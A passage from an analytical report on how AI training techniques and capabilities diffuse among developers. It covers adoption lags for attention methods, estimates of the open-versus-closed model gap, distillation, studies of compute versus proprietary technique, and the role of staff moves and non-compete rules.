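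This probably helps explain why sparse attention spread faster than latent attention. Zhipu added sparse attention at the end of base training, using less than 0.1% of GLM-5's 28.5 trillion training tokens. Moonshot later converted Kimi K3 in a similar way to make K3.1 Pro. Latent attention is normally part of a model from the start. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers that describe ways to convert existing models, but both came out in February 2025, nine months after DeepSeek-V2. Developers can also apply methods for later stages of training, such as the one behind DeepSeek-R1, without replacing the base model.

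The lags in this section end at a model's release, so they include months of training and testing. Zhipu must therefore have decided to use sparse attention well before February 2026.

### Software and hardware support

New techniques need fast low-level code for each kind of chip. DeepSeek had to write its own code for 8-bit training because Nvidia's chips did not directly support separate scales for small groups of numbers. It asked chipmakers to add this feature, and noted that Nvidia had announced that its next generation of chips would support a similar format. A developer that waited for those chips would have less code to write.

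DeepSeek had also chosen the number of attention heads in V3 to suit the H800. Zhipu, which optimised GLM-5 for seven Chinese chip platforms, judged that number unsuitable for other hardware. It used a third fewer heads and made each one larger.

### Good substitutes

Some developers never adopt a technique because they can get the same benefit another way. Raschka lists the memory each model needs per token of text.

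| Model | Main approach | Memory per token |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | Grouped-query attention in every layer | 248 KiB |
| Kimi K2.5 | Latent attention in every layer | 68.6 KiB |
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of layers, grouped-query attention in the rest | 30 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mostly Mamba-2 layers, with a few of grouped-query attention | 8 KiB |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of storing data for every token. With them, Alibaba and Nvidia used less memory per token than Moonshot did with latent attention, though the models differ in size. A fixed-size summary can lose details, and when Zhipu converted half the layers of its 9-billion-parameter model to Gated DeltaNet, the model's score on long texts fell by 11 points. Still, neither Alibaba nor Nvidia urgently needed latent attention. MiniMax kept grouped-query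 attention and accepted the higher memory use.

A much larger breakthrough would probably spread faster than these techniques did. Muon roughly halves the compute needed for training, and latent attention stores 3.6 times less data than a common alternative. If a method cut the cost of training tenfold, a company would be more willing to abandon a planned training run to adopt it, and less likely to have a substitute.

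### Uptake inside closed laboratories

All these dates come from developers that publish their designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't disclose the attention methods or optimizers behind their leading models. They may use DeepSeek's techniques, may have tried and rejected them, or may have had something equivalent before DeepSeek published. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 4, both open-weight models, use grouped-query attention, but the companies' leading models may use a different design.

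The lags at closed laboratories could be shorter or longer than the publicly visible lags at open-weight developers. A closed laboratory with plenty of chips could test a published technique within weeks and use it in its next model without outsiders noticing. But many of the open-weight developers are Chinese companies with limited access to advanced chips, so they have a stronger reason to adopt anything that saves compute.

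## Gaps in months between leading and following models

Closed laboratories don't reveal which techniques they use, but outsiders can test the models they release. Several groups have used test scores to estimate how far the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed American ones. Estimates for 2026 range from about 2 to 10 months. They measure how quickly capability spreads, which can differ from how quickly algorithms spread.

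### Turning a score into months

The gap for a following model is the time from when a leading model first scored at least as high to the following model's release.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated this gap for 23 open-weight models, each of which had beaten every earlier open model. The scores came from the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several difficult tests. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 51. The first closed model at that level was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released on 5 March. The gap was therefore 103 days, or 3.4 months.

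By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. So GLM-5.2 was at the level closed models had reached 3.4 months earlier, but nobody could yet measure how long open developers would take to get from 51 to 60.

### Epoch AI's estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. It estimated that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024.

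In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the leading model by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. This time, for each day, it found the best open model available and the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Changing the rule therefore made more difference than the apparent increase from three months to four since Epoch's first estimate. That increase is well within the first estimate's uncertainty.

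According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly in September 2026. In October they trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks, where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Both gaps are longer than the May average, but the earlier estimates covered a much broader mix of abilities, so the difference doesn't show that open models fell further behind over the summer.

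### Public and private tests

An analysis posted on an internet forum in 2026 compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are at least partly secret. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. From about 110 measurements, they estimated that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Both gaps had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

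The most likely reason for the difference is that developers may train on tasks similar to those in public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. But the subject matter could also explain it, because the two sets of benchmarks cover different subjects and all three of the reasoning benchmarks were private.

Some of the private results may overstate the gap. OpenAI had access to material from one of the mathematics benchmarks, which could have raised its scores. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to avoid sending secret questions to the developer, and a faulty setup at the host can lower a model's score.

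### Government evaluations

Estimates of the gap differed even more between tests when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results showed the model to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look worse. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one benchmark, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the difference.

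To combine the tests, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

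DeepSeek V4 was close to the leaders on some tests and far behind on others.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, school mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | Public | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
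| PortBench, translating programs | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Practising for public tests can't explain all of this, because the hacking challenges are public too. The mathematics and science tests were also nearly too easy for all three models, so they no longer distinguished well between the models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The forum analysis found the opposite trend. The paper covers only hacking ability, which UK AISI tested with 70 short tasks and some simulated computer networks that a model had to break into step by step. One of these network attacks would take a human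 expert about 20 hours. The gap was larger on the network tests, but UK AISI gives them less weight because it had only a few.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Zhipu had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. Small choices in how a test is run also affect the results. CAISI used instructions supplied by Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without them.

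### Catch-up times in three eras

SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in a cycle, which a single average hides. In each era, one developer makes an important advance and pulls ahead, and others then work out how to match it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models took to match each era's first leading model, using a different set of tests for each era.

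In the early scaling era, Llama 3.1 405B caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. In the reasoning era, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. The original R1 had matched OpenAI's scores in competition mathematics after 130 days but trailed on the broader set of tests. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

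Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. Three eras give only two comparisons, and the second depends on the choice of leader. Depending on that choice, the time fell from 8.5 months to 4.8, which is close to a halving, or to 6, which is a drop of less than a third.

The average interval between new leading models also fell, from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. A follower that narrowly misses one leading model's score is counted as matching only an earlier one. A tiny difference in score could therefore add about seven months to the measured gap in the first era, but less than two months in the third.

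The different methods give very different answers for the same two models.

| Measurement | Gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | about 2 months | 2 months or less (coding) |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Agent tasks (Cloutier and colleagues) | | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (UK AISI) | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
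| Overall capability (CAISI) | 8 months | 6 months |

About six months is a reasonable summary of the gap between leading and following models in 2026, but the gap for a particular ability could easily be half or twice that.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, at first seemed to have closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (work on the visible parts of websites and apps). Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published, Kimi K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

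Kimi K3 did much worse a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

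Other evidence suggests that Kimi K3 was a more ordinary step forward. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi reports that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Cloutier and colleagues noted that it might score higher than Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

### Release dates and unreleased models

All these gaps are between release dates, which can come months after training ends. Cloutier and colleagues put that delay at 218 days for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimate it at 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5, assuming training of the underlying Mythos model ended in mid-February 2026.

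Followers delay their releases too, so the gap between finished models is

gap between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose two models are released four months apart, and the leader waited 114 days before release while the follower waited 30. The follower was then almost seven months behind. If both had waited equally long, the gap would be four months.

Epoch AI points out that the leading closed companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate probably understates the true gap.

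A method can also spread much faster than release dates suggest. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, most of those five months came after Anthropic had found the method.

### How distillation copies a capability

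Distillation is one reason a follower can stay close to the leader without learning its methods. It usually works like this:

1. The follower collects questions or tasks in an area where its model is weak.
2. A stronger model answers them.
3. The follower discards bad answers, for example by running tests on any code.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.

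For each token y in the stronger model's answer, the training loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the follower's model gave to that token. A token given a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, which falls to 0.22 once training raises the probability to 0.8. Training on millions of tokens makes the follower's model more likely to solve problems the way the stronger one does.

In the original form of distillation, the weaker model learns from the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text itself, but a company that can see only a rival's answers has to train on the text alone.

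An answer to a coding problem shows how to solve that problem but doesn't reveal the optimizer, network design or rewards that the leader used. A developer could distil a model that uses latent attention, for example, and never learn that latent attention exists. The follower also can't learn from the copied answers how to train a better model than the leader's.

### How much compute distillation saves

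The clearest public evidence comes from the smaller Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
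| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples came to only about 4 billion tokens, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored within five points of R1 on MATH. It trailed R1 by more than 20 points on the harder AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions require more knowledge.

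The estimated saving in compute therefore depends heavily on the test. According to Epoch AI, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A company that wants a wide range of abilities should expect a saving closer to the smaller one. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Other improvements also contributed, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six.

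Epoch guesses that distillation can make training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times. It is cautious because small models can't learn to do everything a large one can, and distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks without being as good in general. It adds that a leader can keep its best model private, and that developers who want their models to reason well in many settings still have to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

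The limits of imitation might also explain Kimi K3's uneven results, as The Decoder's headline *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. Closed models often refuse to help with hacking, so a company that trained on their answers would get few good examples to copy. This is only a guess, and Moonshot may just have trained less on hacking tasks.

### The accusations of February 2026

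In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and OpenAI made similar accusations the same month. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested that an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens. On that assumption, Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought that this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. With 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be only 10 billion.

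Anthropic competes with all three companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of the data they used or how much it helped. DeepSeek had already denied a related accusation, that R1 learned to reason from examples written by OpenAI's models.

Outsiders have looked for independent evidence that models were trained on other models' outputs by counting the words and phrases each model uses unusually often and checking which models share them. The overlap suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini. But Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have been trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and it is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves. AI-written text is now common on the web, so a model can end up with another's phrasing without its developer intending it.

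### What the gap implies about algorithms

A gap of six months doesn't mean that algorithms take six months to spread. A shortage of compute could produce the whole gap by itself. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Imagine a follower that learns every new algorithm the moment a leader does but always has a fraction 1/R of the leader's compute. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the follower trails by

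log R ÷ log G years

If R is 10, software improves tenfold a year (Epoch's best guess) and the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year, then G is 40 and the follower trails by 7.5 months. Over Epoch's full range for software progress, 2x to 50x a year, the lag would be 5 to 13 months. The measured gaps are about this size or smaller. Followers may therefore have nearly all of the leaders' important algorithms, or they may be making up for missing ones through distillation, better data or training aimed at the tests.

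Comparisons between individual models are just as hard to interpret. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, almost six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. In the data that Epoch AI published with its May estimate, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, but Kimi K2.5 used only about an eleventh as much training compute. If ordinary software progress reduces the compute needed tenfold each year, it would explain a factor of about three over that period. The rest may have come from better algorithms than OpenAI used for GPT-5, or from distillation and training aimed at the tests. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative.

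The gap between leading and following models can change while algorithms spread at the same speed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. A wider gap for those reasons wouldn't show that American companies had become better at keeping methods secret.

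The gap is still the right measure for someone worried about a dangerous capability, because it shows how soon other developers can offer that capability by any route. Since 2023, open models have usually matched released closed models on broad tests in less than a year, though matching GPT-4 took about 14 months.

An efficient general learning algorithm could break this pattern. A rival could copy many of the skills a model had learned with the algorithm by training on that model's answers. But the rival's own model would still learn new things by the old, inefficient method, so the discoverer could keep the more valuable part of its lead, the ability to learn efficiently, even after the two models scored equally on tests.

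## Estimates of how much performance comes from proprietary technique

How much a rival could gain from a leak depends on how much of a leading model's performance comes from methods that other developers lack. Training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier in the most direct estimate, which would mean a rival has little to gain. That share is probably too high, because the study overstates how much compute some of the best models used.

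### Separating compute from technique

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model, they collected the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, adjusted for guessing. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

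| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The model's score, from 0 to 1. The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer |
| β₀ | A constant |
| β × log₁₀(c) | Scaling: the effect of training compute, c |
| δ | Shared progress: how much better models from a later period do with the same compute |
| ν | The developer effect: how much better a company's models do than those of small developers, with the same compute and in the same period |
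| ε | Everything else about the individual model |

Mertens and colleagues estimated β at 0.789. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.789, or 2.2, which would raise a score of 30% to about 49%.

Microsoft's developer effect was 1.407. If a small developer's model scored 30%, a Microsoft model trained with the same compute would score about 64%. To match that score with compute alone, the small developer would need about 60 times as much (10^(1.407 ÷ 0.789)).

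| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of frontier performance due to compute | 80–90% |
| Efficiency gain from shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5-fold |
| Largest developer advantage over small developers | 61-fold |
| Efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models, after allowing for developer and period | 41-fold |
| Growth in the top model's training compute | about 5,000-fold |

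By this calculation, the growth in compute more than accounts for the rise in the top score, from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Technique mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to that drop.

Models from the same company can differ 41-fold in efficiency. Some of that difference comes from the models' different purposes, but a company's proprietary techniques clearly don't make all its models equally efficient.

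### Problems with the compute figures

Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. They put DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 operations, which is what the formula gives if all 671 billion parameters process each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But the model uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so the true figure is about 3.3 × 10^24, one-eighteenth as much. This error makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it is, and may help explain why its developer effect was the smallest of the ten major companies, at 2.3-fold.

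The figure for GPT-4.5 is also doubtful. OpenAI has not published it, so the study relied on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's high estimate is that the training run used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 165 days. Even at full theoretical speed for 16-bit numbers, those chips could have carried out only 1.4 × 10^27 operations in that time, and real training runs usually achieve less than half that speed.

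Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates and again found that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier. But the top model in that version was DeepSeek-V3, whose log-odds were 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B's. They attribute 1.5 of that difference to extra compute, but with the lower compute figure and the same β, compute contributes only about 0.5. Correcting the compute figure for every such model would also change β, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that technique and data contributed much more at the frontier than the headline result implies.

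Estimates could still be biased even with perfect compute figures, because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025) examined this problem in an earlier study in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether developers with better methods used more training data or less. The developer effects in the newer study account for lasting differences between companies, but not for a company that makes a discovery and then decides to build a much larger model.

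Compute and technique are also hard to separate in principle. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing instability or spreading the work across more chips. A regression counts the extra compute as scaling, even though a rival without those techniques could not have used it.

### What a developer effect includes

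Each developer effect compares a company with small developers, many of which may not have used the best public methods, so it includes ordinary competence as well as proprietary technique. Differences between leading companies are often much smaller. The estimates imply, for example, that OpenAI was only about 1.7 times as efficient as Google.

Even that comparison is uncertain. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which publish little about their methods, are not statistically significant. The estimate for OpenAI is about ten times the efficiency of small developers, but the margin of error runs from a fifth to more than 500 times.

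The developer effects also include data and distillation. Microsoft and Nvidia, which had the largest effects, have both trained small models with help from larger ones. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on AI-written text. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model that completed the 50-fold fall in compute, by cutting down a larger model and then distilling the original into the smaller version. The compute figure for Minitron leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A rival that learned Nvidia's procedure would still need a good large model to start from.

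A developer effect can't show how long a secret lasted, because the equation gives each company one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. A company that kept one valuable method secret throughout could have the same effect as one that found a new method every few months but whose rivals soon learned each one. For the same reason, the study can't show whether secrets have become easier or harder to keep.

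The time periods are also too broad to measure how quickly techniques spread. Estimated shared progress is almost the same for the second period, which ended in June 2024, as for the third, which began in July. Taken literally, this means the field made no shared progress in the final nine months, which is hard to believe.

The data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they didn't know how much compute those models used while answering. The study therefore excludes one of the largest recent advances, and one that OpenAI initially kept secret.

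If leading companies keep more of their methods to themselves, followers will catch up more slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that followers would still catch up in the long run, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely.

### The compute needed to discover a method

Many important methods took little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text) that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

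| Innovation | Purpose | Operations used | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Network design | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

All the experiments in the Transformer paper together used about as many operations as one H100 performs in a day and a half at a third of its full speed. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about 80,000 times as many.

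A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total compute, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Their inventors could check them without training a whole model, but some tests needed many chips.

Barnett also found that about half of the innovations took no more operations to develop than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Small groups could therefore have rediscovered many of these methods if the inventors had kept them secret.

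This may become harder. Among innovations that used significant compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will take 10^24 operations in 2028.

The catalogue also understates the resources needed to discover these methods. It counts only published experiments, which leaves out most failed attempts and often the later work showing that a method still helped in large models. Barnett also had to leave out anything that closed companies haven't published, and he did not look at methods for later stages of training, such as reasoning. Those companies' secret methods may have taken far more resources to find.

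### Gains that grow with compute

The comparison of Transformers with LSTMs suggested that a rival with little compute gains less from a method, and the same is true of algorithmic progress as a whole. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the innovations they considered from 2012 to 2023 together improved efficiency less than 100-fold in small training runs. Extrapolating to a large 2023 run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they estimated a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and from DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should train smaller models on more text.

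In Epoch AI's reading of their curves, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the gain rises smoothly between those points, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gets a gain about 2.6 times smaller. A method that gave the leader a 26-fold gain would then give that developer only a tenfold gain.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary models also grows with compute, and predicted that a well-chosen design would be more than seven times as efficient at 10^22 operations. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain for this technique, so they may have underestimated how much progress depends on scale.

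Mertens and colleagues tested whether extra compute had become more valuable over time, as it should if new methods work better at scale. Their estimates of this value rose in later periods, but not by a statistically significant amount. Errors in the compute figures for large models also make this a weak test.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even make small models worse and large ones better. A small group that tested such a method might reject it, even after learning about it from a leak.

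However, what developers were looking for may partly explain why gains tend to grow with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers found methods suited to large training runs because companies were rapidly increasing their compute. With less compute, they might have found methods that help small runs more. Barnett makes a similar point about how researchers would respond to limits on compute.

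### Why copying costs less than discovering

Companies spend most of their research compute on work other than training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
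|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures are rough. Epoch AI started from press reports that the company had spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, a cost its accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that period was two years, which gives $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. It then estimated the cost of each final training run. For GPT-4.5, the middle values of its ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which comes to roughly $390 million.

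The other 90% went to experiments, AI-generated training data and models that OpenAI never released. A follower that knows which ideas worked can skip many of the failed experiments that the discoverer had to run. If it needed only the final run, it would use about a tenth of the discoverer's compute budget. The manufacturers in Mansfield's study spent about 65% as much on imitation as the innovators had spent on the original products.

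A follower will rarely save that much, because it still has to generate data, find bugs and adapt the method to its own chips. MiniMax and Zhipu both trailed the frontier, yet they spent most of their research compute on work other than final runs. Zhipu's share for final runs was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's was larger, which might mean that it saved money by copying, but much of the difference comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle how much followers save.

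### Limits for a new kind of algorithm

These estimates describe gradual progress within one family of methods, mainly Transformers trained on large amounts of text, so they don't limit how much a new kind of algorithm could add. The regression assumes that ten times as much compute improves the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every developer. That assumption might not hold at all for a method that learned from far less data. The compute used for past innovations also doesn't show how much it would take to find something unlike them.

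If an efficient general learning algorithm ran on cheap hardware, the final training run would be a tiny part of the total cost. A follower that knew the method might then cut its costs by far more than the factor of ten that OpenAI's spending suggests.

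## Staff moves, leaks and theft

Followers can learn a method by hiring people who have used it, by reading leaked material, or by stealing it. Hiring is probably the most important route, because people bring know-how that was never written down. It is also the hardest to measure, since nobody records what a new employee tells their colleagues. The known leaks and thefts have mostly involved weights, software and hardware designs. Nobody has publicly shown that a company built a leading model with a stolen training method.

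### Companies founded by former employees

Several senior researchers left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and Tom Brown, whose name comes first on the GPT-3 paper. By December 2021 Anthropic had published experiments on its own 52-billion-parameter language model, five months before Meta released its full-size copy of GPT-3. OpenAI had already published GPT-3's design, so the founders didn't need to take secrets with them. Their advantage was experience in training very large models, which few people elsewhere had.

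Mistral started even faster. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, where he had worked on the 2022 study of how to balance model size against training text. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, where they had worked on its LLaMA models. They founded Mistral in April 2023 and in September released a 7-billion-parameter model that outscored Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the tests they reported. Here too, most of the underlying methods were public.

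Anthropic and Mistral each raised more than $100 million within months of starting, so know-how was only part of what they needed.

### Meta's recruitment drive

After its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, Meta tried to catch up by hiring. In June it agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Over the summer the group recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million.

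Meta released the group's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The company said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, its model from a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year across the whole field, so Meta could have made a similar gain by adopting public methods and improving its data. The figure therefore doesn't show that the recruits brought secrets with them. The recruits may have helped mainly by making fewer mistakes.

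### How often researchers move

The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

These rates make it hard to keep a method inside one company. Suppose 30 people at a company know a method and leave at the rate SignalFire estimated for OpenAI, about 18% a year. Five or six would leave in the first year. If one leaver in five joins a competitor, the chance that at least one of the 30 does so within a year is about two-thirds. This is only a rough illustration, because senior researchers with valuable shares may stay longer than average, and someone who joins a rival may not share the method.

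Some people move more than once. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and had joined Thinking Machines Lab by February 2025. In January 2026, three people who had left OpenAI to help start Thinking Machines returned, and OpenAI could benefit from whatever they had learned while away.

Staff moves don't necessarily help followers more than leaders. Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions, and that companies with more compute can also pay higher salaries. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A leader that hires the best people from smaller companies may gain more know-how than it loses.

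### Non-compete clauses and notice periods

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872, so an engineer in San Francisco can leave one AI company on Friday and start at another on Monday. The engineer may not hand over trade secrets but can use general skills and experience. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston, where employers could enforce non-competes.

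British courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable, and employers can also require long notice periods, during which they pay staff to stay at home. In April 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of six months to a year for some staff in Britain.

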